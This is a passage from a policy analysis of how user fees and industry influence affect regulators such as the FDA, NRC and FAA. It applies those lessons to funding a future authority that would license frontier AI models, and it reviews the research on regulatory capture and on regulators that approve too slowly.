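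Limits on how the FDA could spend the fees had a more worrying effect. At first, it could spend them only on work between a drug's application and the decision on it. When the FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, fees could help pay for the review but not for monitoring the drug's effects on patients afterwards. The law strengthened drug review but not the office where David Graham studied side effects, without any firm asking for a favour. Congress later let the FDA spend fees on safety monitoring too.

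### Industry's part in setting the goals

The act must be renewed every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter", which lists what the agency will do in return for the fees. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has generally accepted these terms unchanged, partly because the FDA cannot do without the money. The letters have grown longer, and the last one was 71 pages (Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII’s Big Commitments*).

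The FDA negotiated the fee agreement for 2028 to 2032 mainly with industry. Its public log, *PDUFA VIII*, lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups, consumer groups and others. The FDA's (2026) minutes of a session that March list ten agency officials and seven representatives of two trade associations, PhRMA and BIO, including employees of Pfizer, Amgen, Bayer and Vertex. FDA minutes from the same talks record the two sides proposing and accepting changes to the letter's wording. Consumer groups heard an overview of the agreement in April and raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). In May the agency held a half-hour meeting to tell patient and consumer groups that the negotiations had finished.

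At least one change favored the companies. The Trump administration wanted more early trials in the United States, and the FDA proposed a $10 million penalty for firms that first tested a drug in people abroad. BioCentury (2026) reported in April that industry seemed to have turned the penalty into a $2 million discount for testing in the United States. The published proposal halves the application fee if at least one phase 1 trial is based there.

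Most of the draft letter concerns procedure, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). For example, companies would get new meetings about faults in their factories, and the FDA could extend its deadline once, by three months, while a company fixed them. BIO (2026) says that user fees don't change any safety standards, and nothing in the summary contradicts this. But the letter also requires an outside study of how to reduce avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions, all of which applicants dislike. Apparently nobody in the negotiations asked for a similar study of approvals that the FDA should have refused.

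The FDA published the draft agreement on 14 August 2026, held a public meeting in September and took comments until 16 October. The health secretary must send the agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027, and the power to collect fees expires on 30 September 2027. If Congress does not renew it by then, the agency will have to rely on its reserves and public money.

### Do deadlines make approvals riskier?

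The FDA usually aims to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within 6. Since 2012, the review period for entirely new drugs has started only after a 60-day initial check, so the goals for them are 12 and 8 months from submission. The Chamber of Commerce gives the same figures as median approval times, so these deadlines seem to determine when a typical approval comes.

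PDUFA deadlines are less strict than they sound. No law compels the FDA to meet them, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out. The FDA can also meet a deadline by refusing the drug. Silence does not count as approval, although it did under the 1938 act and would under November's House bill on AI. But a reviewer with doubts and two weeks left may find it easier to approve a drug than to write a defensible refusal.

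Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested for this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They used the approval times of all new drugs the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 (Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008)). After deadlines came in, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Among drugs submitted since 1993, they then compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time.

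| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawn from sale for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would be. The interval is wide because very few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the true figure could be anywhere from under 3% to about 36%.

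In a letter to the journal that July, three FDA staff, including Robert Temple, who had audited the Anturane deaths, argued that the dataset contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the finding. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their data and stood by their conclusion. The original ratios deserve little weight, since moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other could change them a lot. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published a fuller analysis in the *American Journal of Political Science*, which again linked approvals just before deadlines to more withdrawals and safety warnings.

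Even if the pattern is real, rushed reviews may not be the only cause. Reviewers finish easy cases early, so drugs approved near a deadline may be the difficult ones. But the hardest cases should miss the deadline, and the comparison group included those drugs, which weakens this explanation.

Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found a similar pattern that user fees don't explain. In a 2021 paper they showed that drug approvals in several countries rise in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in those periods later had more reports of serious harm, including deaths. Officials evidently hurry before holidays even without an industry deadline, which suggests that any harm comes from time pressure and not from who pays.

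### What the fees achieved

Faster reviews also save lives, and Ernst Berndt, Tomas Philipson and others tried to measure the gain in two studies. The first, in 2005, accounted for the fact that approval times were already falling before 1992. It found that the fee act had shortened them considerably more, with no significant change in the proportion of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons.

In 2008 the same two economists and two colleagues estimated the act's benefits and harms. They valued earlier access to new drugs at $14 billion to $31 billion for patients and companies together, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs submitted under the first two versions of the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000 years of life, on assumptions they considered extreme.

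Even the highest estimate of harm is well below the lowest estimate of benefit. But the calculation leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. It also converts money into years of life, so part of the estimated health gain is company profit. The result favors the fee act over the slow, understaffed FDA of the 1980s, which few people want to return to.

Neither study shows whether taxpayers' money would have done as well. An earlier study by Carpenter and others (*Health Affairs*, 2003) suggests that it would have, because review times fell as the FDA's staff grew, whoever paid for the staff. That fits the advice in the 2008 deadline paper. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that safety might improve if approval depended less on deadlines and more on "stable growth in FDA resources".

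### How other regulators are paid

Maryanne Demasi compared drug regulators for the *BMJ* in 2022 and found that industry fees were common almost everywhere. The table shows her European figures beside the American ones.

| Authority | Who pays |
| --- | --- |
| FDA, for drug reviews | Firms 77%, taxpayers 23% |
| European Medicines Agency | Firms 89%, the rest mostly from the EU |
| MHRA, the British medicines regulator | Firms 86%, the rest mostly from the government |
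| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Licensees and applicants, nearly all of it by law |
| FAA, for certifying aircraft | Mostly the public, including taxes on tickets and fuel |

The European Medicines Agency passes part of each fee to the national authorities that assess the medicine. Its committee picks those authorities, so the applicant cannot choose its assessors. Under another European procedure, used for many ordinary medicines such as generics, the firm chooses which country's authority leads the assessment, and pays that authority. A regulator known for being difficult could lose this work, which gives it a stronger incentive to be lenient than anything in the American system.

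The NRC bills applicants by the hour and also charges each power reactor more than $5 million a year. A longer review doesn't increase the agency's budget, because Congress sets that budget and the fees reimburse the Treasury. Reactor owners who want lower fees have to persuade Congress to shrink the NRC. Such lobbying is also a form of influence over the agency, and it is stronger when Congress already wants faster licensing.

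An authority can be too lenient towards firms that pay it nothing. The FAA charges American manufacturers no fee for certifying a new design, yet its managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Taxpayers also funded the laboratory that released weak flu vaccine.

### When five firms pay

The FDA collected annual fees on 2,781 products in 2025, so it can displease any one company without risking much of its income. An authority for frontier AI models would have far fewer payers. If it needed $100 million a year and raised all of it from fees, it would depend more on each company.

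| | 200 equal payers | Five equal payers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each pays | $0.5 million | $20 million |
| Income lost if one leaves | 0.5% | 20% |
| How long a ten-week reserve covers the loss | About 38 years | Just under one year |

(Ten weeks' reserve is the minimum that the FDA's fee law now aims for, and equals about 19% of a year's spending.)

If larger firms pay higher fees, the authority could depend even more heavily on one firm. If five firms paid 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its income, losing the largest would cut that income by 40%. A firm could leave by failing, merging with a rival or moving its releases to another country. It could influence the authority without threatening to leave, because every official could work out how many colleagues' salaries depended on it. Five firms can also agree on what they want from a regulator more easily than 200 can.

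An authority that ran its own tests would depend more on fees from the firms it licenses. The FDA spends $1.76 billion a year even though it doesn't pay for any of the trials it judges. An AI authority that also had to buy computing power and hire people to probe models would need more money per decision, and that money would come from the same few firms. This is a reason for caution about proposals such as Representative Jayapal's, under which federal testing of AI would rely on charter fees.

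### Which remedies would still work

Making the fee non-refundable is easy and works however many firms pay. It removes the most direct financial incentive to approve an application, because the authority keeps the money either way. But a refused firm can still decide not to apply again next year, so a refusal could reduce the authority's future income.

Pooling applicants' fees protects reviewers' independence less in a small industry. The FDA stresses that a payment is "not a fee for service" and that all fees go into one fund. With thousands of products, no reviewer's job depends on any one drug. If only five firms paid equal fees, pooling would hide the link in the accounts, but a fifth of the money would still come from the firm under review.

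An AI authority should also be careful about copying the American practice of charging annual fees on approved drugs. The practice is harmless while a fixed total is divided among thousands of products, but an authority that charged a set annual fee for each released model would lose a year's fee every time it refused a licence. It should charge developers for being in the business, whether or not their latest model has a licence.

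A levy set by statute, like the one that funds the FDA's tobacco programme, helps most. Congress fixed the programme's total at $712 million a year, with no expiry date, and manufacturers pay according to their share of a market that a few large companies dominate. In the example, if one of the five AI firms left, the other four would each pay $25 million instead of $20 million, and the authority would lose no income. It also would not have to negotiate its goals with the firms every five years. But the remaining firms' bills would rise by 25%, which would give them a good reason to ask Congress for a smaller authority.

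Funding the authority entirely from taxes would end its dependence on the firms but leave it relying on the annual budget. The FAA had public money and still lacked enough staff to oversee Boeing's delegates. A statutory levy, combined with a guaranteed minimum of public money and a reserve large enough to cover the loss of the biggest payer, would protect an AI authority better than a levy or public money alone.

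## Regulatory capture and how to show it

Regulatory capture requires an industry to have deliberately turned regulation in its own favour. Critics often treat a regulator's dependence on an industry's fees as proof of capture, but it shows only that the regulator has a reason to favour the industry. Scholars have argued for 70 years about how capture happens, but have given less attention to how to prove it.

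### Four accounts

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory agencies have a life cycle. Public anger at an industry produces a new agency, which is zealous but inexperienced. The public and Congress then lose interest, so the agency has few allies when firms object to its decisions, and it gradually learns to get along with the firms. In old age it mostly protects the industry, until a scandal starts the cycle again.

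Japan's nuclear authority, founded in 2012 after the Fukushima disaster, is roughly as strict as Bernstein would have expected a young agency to be. But the FDA was more than 50 years old when Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide, and it became stricter afterwards, so public attention may matter more than an agency's age.

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. On this view, an agency can favour its industry from the start. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". According to ProMarket (2021), he borrowed from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a rule transfers $100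 million a year from 100 million customers to ten firms. Each firm gains $10 million and will pay lobbyists to keep the rule, while each customer loses $1 and probably never hears of it. Stigler thought industries mainly wanted protection from competitors, for example through state laws that let only licensed people practise a trade.

In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, modelled a politician who needs support from both an industry and its customers, and so does not give the industry everything it wants. For example, a monopoly with no costs that sells 100 − P units at a price of P dollars makes the most profit, $2,500, by charging $50. If the politician forces the price down to $45, the firm makes $2,475, or 1% less, but its customers' gain from buying the product rises by 21%. Because the politician can please customers at little cost to the firm, the price ends up between the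 competitive level and the monopoly level, depending on how well each side organises. By the same logic, a licensing authority would be more lenient in decisions that few people outside the industry notice.

Peltzman later took a less absolute view than Stigler's. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that even rules that do good on balance can restrict competition. For instance, large drug companies can afford the trials the FDA requires far more easily than small ones can.

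James Kwak, a law professor, describes a less deliberate process, which he calls cultural capture. Officials who deal with an industry every day may come to share its assumptions and struggle to see problems differently. This can happen without a bribe or the promise of a job, and the officials may not notice it. Many FAA staff said their managers regarded manufacturers as customers, which could be an example of cultural capture.

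### What counts as proof

Stigler thought that a law's "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", so researchers should start by finding out who gained. But every rule benefits someone, so this search will always find winners. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the example of an American limit on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they complied with it, and presumed that they wanted to keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also have kept the limit in place.

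They are just as sceptical of a letter that early writers on capture, including Bernstein, relied on. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to have the commission that regulated railroads abolished, because he expected it to adopt the "business and railroad view of things" as it got older. The letter records one well-connected lawyer's prediction and is not evidence of what the commission did.

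Carpenter and Moss would require a claim of capture to establish three things:

1. A defensible account of the public interest, specific enough for someone to prove it wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry that it intended to produce the shift, and that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that firms had a motive or benefited is not enough to prove capture, which also requires intent. This applies to cultural capture too. If officials change their minds because ideas have changed generally, that is not capture unless firms deliberately set out to change those ideas at the public's expense.

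Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for proving capture. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, suggests that perhaps no case would meet it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which American airlines could fly which routes, comes closest, but even there they find industry's influence hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, and consider false accusations the more common mistake. The standard is also easier to meet after a disaster or a lawsuit. Firms seldom announce that they intend to harm the public, so the evidence usually comes from internal documents, which outsiders tend not to see before then. An industry could therefore capture an agency for years without anyone being able to prove it.

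Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which the public is still better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced. Suppose an impartial authority would save 1,000 lives a year, and industry influence reduces that to 600. The capture is weak, because abolishing the authority would lead to 600 more deaths a year. If firms also used the licences to keep out rivals whose products would have saved 700 people a year, the capture would be strong. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

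Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases where an industry gets a regulator to weaken its rules. Deregulation, which Stigler and his followers often saw as the remedy for capture, makes no sense in these cases because weaker rules are what the industry wanted. A safety authority is more likely to face corrosive capture than capture that keeps out new entrants, since all the firms in an industry can agree on wanting cheaper compliance, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

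### An agency protecting its reputation

Large firms often get their licences faster, which looks like capture. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows mathematically that an uncaptured regulator could produce the same pattern.

His regulator cares about its reputation for protecting consumers. Approving a dangerous drug would damage that reputation, and approval is hard to reverse, so waiting for more evidence has value. But delay annoys the firm and patients who want the drug. The regulator approves a drug only when the benefits of approval exceed both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

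In the model, the harm reviewers have observed by time t is X(t) = μt + σz(t), where μ is the drug's true rate of harm, σ measures how noisy the evidence is, and z(t) is a random term with variance t. Dividing X(t) by t gives an estimate of μ with a typical error of σ/√t, so halving the error takes four times as long.

Reviewers already know something about a firm that has sent them many drugs. If they would want 12 months of evidence from an unfamiliar firm, and that knowledge is worth four months of evidence, the familiar firm waits only eight. Carpenter found that such a firm can expect faster approval even if its safety record is worse than average, because the regulator knows more about it. Patients with no treatment press hard for the first drug for a disease, so later drugs face longer reviews even if they are known to be better.

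Carpenter assumed, and did not try to prove, that regulators care about their reputations, and he thinks capture and reputation can operate together. Even so, his model means that approval times alone are poor evidence of capture. Zucker's *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* likewise gives two possible causes for the favourable treatment of early drugs, capture and the influence of organised patients. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find out what the firms did to get their advantage, as the third part of the Carpenter and Moss standard requires.

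### Officials who leave for industry

The hope of a better-paid job is one of the most plausible motives for leniency. In 2016 two doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, published a study of 55 FDA reviewers who had worked on approvals of cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. According to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, 26 of them had left the agency, and 15 of those went on to work or consult for drug companies. (Prasad is the same doctor who became head of the FDA's vaccine centre in 2025.)

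The study shows that FDA reviewers often move to industry, but not that this affects their decisions. The FDA kept its refusals secret, so Bien and Prasad could not check whether reviewers who later joined industry had refused fewer drugs. Joshua Sharfstein, formerly the FDA's second-in-command, told KFF Health News that so many people check each decision that one reviewer could hardly bias it unnoticed.

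Patent examiners' decisions are much better documented. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms, mostly law firms, that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. These patents were cited 21% to 27% less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

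Examiners may join firms whose work they already liked, so, as Chicago Booth notes, favouring a future employer does not by itself prove that an examiner was hoping for a job. But Tabakovic and Wollmann found that departing examiners were also more generous to other firms near their future employer, and to firms near their old universities, in areas where many of them ended up working. Examiners who stayed did not favour firms near their universities. The effect was also strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners' honest preferences would be unlikely to follow both geography and the job market. Even so, Tabakovic and Wollmann say that their results do not imply explicit deals.

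Patent examiners may find it easier to be lenient than FDA reviewers do, because they work largely alone and their supervisors mostly rubber-stamp their decisions. The best evidence on drugs is an accounting dissertation, *The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023). Yang followed 724 reviewers and 1,121 applications from 2009 to 2019, and found that about a fifth of the reviewers left for drug companies. Those who left were no more likely than others to approve a drug in the first round, but drugs approved by supervisors who later joined industry had more reported side effects. Junior reviewers who later left took longer over their reviews, perhaps to impress future employers.

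Yang's measure of quality is imperfect, because reports of side effects also depend on how many people take a drug and how closely doctors watch them. But the difference between supervisors and juniors makes sense, since only supervisors have much power to be lenient. Yang also found that companies with more experienced former reviewers on their staff later produced safer drugs, so banning reviewers from joining companies could do harm.

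Studies of other agencies reach different conclusions. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite work that found no sign of capture among bank examiners. They also cite a study in which law firms defending companies against the US financial markets regulator preferred to hire the regulator's tougher prosecutors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also concludes that the revolving door's effects differ between agencies.

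### Fukushima, the 737 MAX and aducanumab

People have blamed capture for all three failures. The MAX has two rows in the table because Boeing's account of its flight-control software, MCAS, is a separate matter from the FAA's growing reliance on Boeing's employees.

| Case | Public interest | Shift away from it | Industry action and intent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fukushima | Reactors should survive a credible tsunami or a long power cut | Repeated, from the early 1990s to 2011 | Strong evidence | Capture |
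| 737 MAX: approval of MCAS | No single fault should cause a crash | One aircraft | Boeing meant to avoid extra pilot training | Error and missing information |
| 737 MAX: more delegation | Disputed | Repeated | Manufacturers openly sought it | Possibly weak capture |
| Aducanumab | Patients should get drugs that work | One drug | FDA officials took much of the initiative | Conflict of interest |

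The public interest is fairly easy to define in the two engineering cases. Someone could still argue that the risk of a great tsunami was too small to justify the cost of preparing for it, but that argument is not very convincing for a measure as cheap as protecting emergency generators from flooding. The public interest is harder to define for aducanumab, because some people with Alzheimer's would rather have a drug that may not work than none, and Congress allows accelerated approval partly for their sake.

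The shift also has to be consistent or repeated. Japan's regulators met that condition. One body let the companies avoid precautions against long power cuts in the early 1990s, and another let them avoid precautions against tsunamis from 2006 onwards. Aducanumab was a single approval, and such problems seem to have been uncommon.

The main evidence of capture at Fukushima is the companies' conduct. They drafted the official argument against a rule on power cuts, and the parliamentary commission found that they had delayed or weakened other rules. The economy ministry wanted nuclear power to expand and might have restrained its own agency without the companies' help. But a body outside the ministry dropped the rule, so the companies probably caused an appreciable part of the shift in regulation. The capture was probably weak, meaning that the regulation was still better than none, since even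 a timid inspectorate does some good. Japan nevertheless replaced both the agency and the outside body, the remedy Carpenter and Moss suggest for strong corrosive capture.

Boeing deliberately presented its MCAS software as nothing new, but nobody has shown that it meant to get a dangerous design past the FAA. The FAA's key engineers did not know about the stronger version of the software.

The growth of delegation looks more like capture, because a Boeing official co-chaired the committee that recommended it. But Congress had openly asked the FAA to work with industry, and there is a reasonable argument that some delegation makes flying safer. Capture remains unproven without agreement on how much delegation the public interest required.

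*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* says the approval fits the capture story, but that this story does not fully explain how the FDA and industry deal with each other. The main difficulty for the capture story is that the FDA, not Biogen, proposed both the joint analysis and the broad licence. Carpenter's model offers another explanation, since the drug's first patients were well organised and had few alternatives, but an agency protecting its reputation should have listened to its statisticians.

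Two of the officials responsible also moved to industry. BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring 'Revolving Door' Debate Front and Center* reports that Patrizia Cavazzoni became Pfizer's chief medical officer about a month after leaving the FDA in January 2025, and that Billy Dunn had made a similar move. There is no evidence that either was thinking of a future job when they approved aducanumab.

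### Politicians or industry?

Politicians can also pressure an authority to depart from its evidence for their own reasons. Recent events at the FDA show why it matters who applied the pressure and who gained.

Some of the clearest interventions hurt drug companies. In April 2025 Sara Brenner, then the FDA's second-in-command, told officials to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. The agency approved the vaccine a month later with new restrictions, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. Prasad was also behind the short-lived refusal to review Moderna's flu vaccine in February 2026, which the director of the vaccine review office had opposed in a memo. The FDA reversed the refusal within days of President Trump complaining to FDA commissioner Marty Makary about the agency's handling of vaccines, according to BioSpace's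 *Makary, Prasad Under Fire as FDA Turmoil Reaches President Trump*.

Moderna benefited from that reversal, but this isn't evidence of capture. There is no sign that the company prompted the president, and it got a review, not a licence. The episode shows that political appointees could override the reviewers in either direction within two weeks. If a White House office has asked CAISSI's AI testers for informal reports, as former officials allege, that is also political control rather than capture, unless a company was behind the requests.

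Makary's priority vouchers are harder to classify. They promise very fast reviews for drugs that serve "national priorities", and the White House has repeatedly announced them alongside companies' agreements to cut prices. The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* says that George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, and Brenner both declined to sign approvals under the scheme, Brenner after looking into its legality. Richard Pazdur, who succeeded Tidmarsh in November 2025, also thought the scheme might be illegal and objected to plans to exclude career scientists from politically important matters, according to Diamond and Roubein's *Top FDA drug regulator raises alarms about expediting approvals*. By January he was saying that the firewall between political appointees and drug reviews had been breached, as Sutter (2026) reported in *Commissioner’s National Priority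 Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*.

The companies gained something valuable, but politicians set the terms and got the price cuts they wanted. The month Pazdur took over, industry groups complained to Trump that the FDA had become erratic, which an industry in control of its regulator would be unlikely to do. The scheme is still a risk to impartial licensing, because although the rules on user fees stop a firm from buying favourable treatment, a firm can now get a faster review by pleasing the White House.

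The case of flavoured vapes comes closest to showing capture. Makary, who resigned as head of the FDA in May 2026, said in November that White House and health department aides had put a lot of pressure on the agency to approve more vapes and had been "catering to lobbyists" (Tobacco Reporter, *Former FDA Head Accuses Administration of Favoring Vape Industry*, 2026). The FDA authorised fruit-flavoured vapes this year (The Straits Times, *White House pulls FDA chief nominee Heidi Overton before hearing, Axios says*, 2026).

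An industry can influence a regulator by persuading the regulator's superiors. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the body that assesses whether medicines are worth their cost to Britain's health service, uses the term "corporate bias" for a theory in which industry may influence ministers and legislators as well as regulators. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also covers influence through ministers and legislators, provided the industry sought it deliberately.

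The evidence on vapes is incomplete on each count. The public interest depends on whether flavours help more adult smokers to switch than they attract children, which data could answer. The authorisations were a change of policy. CBS News has several sources for the White House pressure on Makary, but the claim about lobbyists comes mainly from Makary himself, who left after a series of disputes and has a reason to describe his departure favourably. Records of what tobacco companies asked the aides to do, and of what FDA reviewers had recommended beforehand, would do much to settle that claim. From January, Democrats will control the congressional committees that can demand those records.

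## Authorities that refuse or delay too much

An authority that doesn't favour the industry can still do serious harm by refusing products that would help people, or by taking years to approve them. This failure gets less attention because its victims are hard to identify. The family of someone killed by a bad drug can testify to Congress, but the family of someone who died while a good drug was under review has usually never heard of the drug. Officials are also more likely to be honoured for blocking a harmful drug than for approving a useful one early. President Kennedy, for example, gave Frances Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the American market.

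### Two kinds of error

A licensing authority can approve a harmful product or refuse a useful one. Suppose a product has a probability p of being harmful, the harm would cost H, and a safe product would bring a benefit B. An impartial authority should approve when

p × H < (1 − p) × B

Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing 200 units of harm and otherwise brings 3 units of benefit. The expected harm is 2 and the expected benefit is 2.97, so the authority should approve it. But officials who expect to be blamed for visible harm may give that harm double weight. They would then compare an expected harm of 4 with a benefit of 2.97 and refuse.

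The highest risk worth accepting is B/(B + H), which is about 1.5% here. Officials who give harm double weight accept at most about 0.7%, so they wrongly refuse every product with a risk between those two levels. If few products fall in that range, their caution makes little difference.

Visibility can also push officials towards approval. In the 1960s a shortage of flu vaccine would have been more obvious than a weak vaccine, and the Division of Biologics Standards released weak lots.

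### Peltzman and the drug lag

The best-known attempt to measure the harm from refusing drugs is Peltzman (1973), *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, which studied the 1962 law requiring firms to prove that a new drug worked. It found that firms introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years up to 1962, using prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

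Peltzman argued that most of the lost drugs would have been useful, because doctors had kept prescribing the pre-1962 drugs after several years' experience of them. He estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

Peltzman's equation rests on only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Research also became less productive in Britain in the 1960s, though less sharply, so the law was probably not the only cause of the decline, but it was probably a large one. Peltzman cites figures showing that the United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

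The claim that the law did not improve the quality of drugs is weaker. Peltzman used the American Medical Association's evaluations to identify drugs that might not work, or that were no better than a cheaper alternative. These drugs made up 16 of the 80 evaluated from 1960 to 1962, and nine of the 94 evaluated from 1964 to 1970. He thought the difference could be due to chance, and that the money wasted on such drugs was small anyway. His main test also assumes that doctors can tell from experience which drugs work. For many diseases they can't, which is why firms run controlled trials.

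Milton Friedman publicised the findings in *Newsweek*, as Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) recounts. Policymakers gave an "exceedingly chilly reception" to attempts to work out whether the FDA was too strict or too lax, according to an essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

By then critics were complaining of a "drug lag", meaning that Americans got new drugs later than people elsewhere or not at all. According to another Cato Institute article, they pointed to a fall from 50 new drugs a year in 1955–60 to 17 in 1965–70. That fall looks worse than the one in Peltzman's figures partly because 1955–60 includes the peak.

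Both sides can cite individual drugs. Practolol, a heart drug, went on sale in Britain in 1970, and critics counted it among the treatments that Americans were missing. It damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But other drugs of the same type proved valuable, and Americans waited years longer than Europeans for several of them.

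The lag has since largely disappeared, partly because user fees paid for more reviewers, and the FDA now usually licenses new drugs before Europe does. Some critics still want much less regulation. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a chapter from the campaigning site FDAReview.org, argues that the agency does more harm than good. Part of its case is that doctors can prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA never assessed. But those drugs have already passed safety tests for another use, so they are a poor guide to a market with no tests.

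The COVID-19 vaccines are a better argument for speed. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that approving them quickly in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine three weeks after the company applied, and still had results from a trial of more than 40,000 people.

### What AIDS activists changed

People with AIDS in the 1980s, unusually, knew that delay could kill them. On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters organised by the campaign group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 175. Eight days later the agency announced that it could approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after phase 2 trials. From 1989 thousands of patients who could not join a trial of the drug ddI got it through a separate scheme while the trial went on. In 1992 the FDA introduced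 accelerated approval, the route it later used for aducanumab.

The protesters were right that a single standard of proof did not suit everyone. A drug that works brings a far larger benefit to a patient who is likely to die within two years without treatment. Raising B from 3 to 30 in the example lifts the highest acceptable risk from 1.5% to 13%.

Faster access also meant less evidence about which drugs worked. Doctors had been giving AZT to people who had HIV but no symptoms, and in 1993 a large European trial, Concorde, found that those who started early lived no longer than those who waited. The following year the Treatment Action Group, founded by former members of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to give a new drug, saquinavir, accelerated approval without a larger trial. The group still wanted treatments quickly, but it had learned that patients also needed this evidence.

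### The reactors that nobody built

*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (White House), an order signed by President Trump, states that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that firms later completed, and has authorised only a fraction of that number since. American Action Forum (2026), a centre-right think tank, counts only two reactors that started up in nearly 40 years under the previous licensing process.

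These totals are weak evidence of whether the NRC was too strict. For most of the earlier period, the Atomic Energy Commission issued the licences, and it had a duty to promote reactors. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, when demand for electricity slowed and building costs rose. The NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but utilities finished only two of them, at more than twice the original budget.

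NuScale, which designed a small water-cooled reactor, is a better example for the critics. The company spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026). The technical review took about three and a half years, until August 2020, and the NRC did not formally certify the design until January 2023. Dave and colleagues, who propose using AI to speed up such reviews, blame a review split by chapter among separate branches, and arguments over vague terms such as "credible event".

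NuScale caused some of the delay itself by changing parts of the design, including the emergency cooling valves, during the review. Some of the $500 million paid for engineering that any developer would need. The review also improved the design. In 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked whether water with too little boron, which absorbs neutrons, could collect after an accident and restart the chain reaction, and NuScale changed the design.

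The NRC approved a more powerful version in May 2025, in under two years. That was less than a week after Trump signed his order, so the order cannot have caused the improvement. By then NuScale had lost its first customer, a group of utilities in Utah and nearby states that cancelled its project in 2023 as costs rose.

### Congress and the president set deadlines

The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which both parties supported, cut the NRC's hourly fees for advanced reactors and required the agency to rewrite its mission statement. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the act also required the agency to complete public hearings within two years of accepting an application.

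Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, went much further. It gave the NRC 18 months to revise all its rules (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). The new rules were to give the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether a firm may build and run a new reactor, and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The order also called for caps on the hourly fees the NRC could recover, so applicants would not have to pay for overruns.

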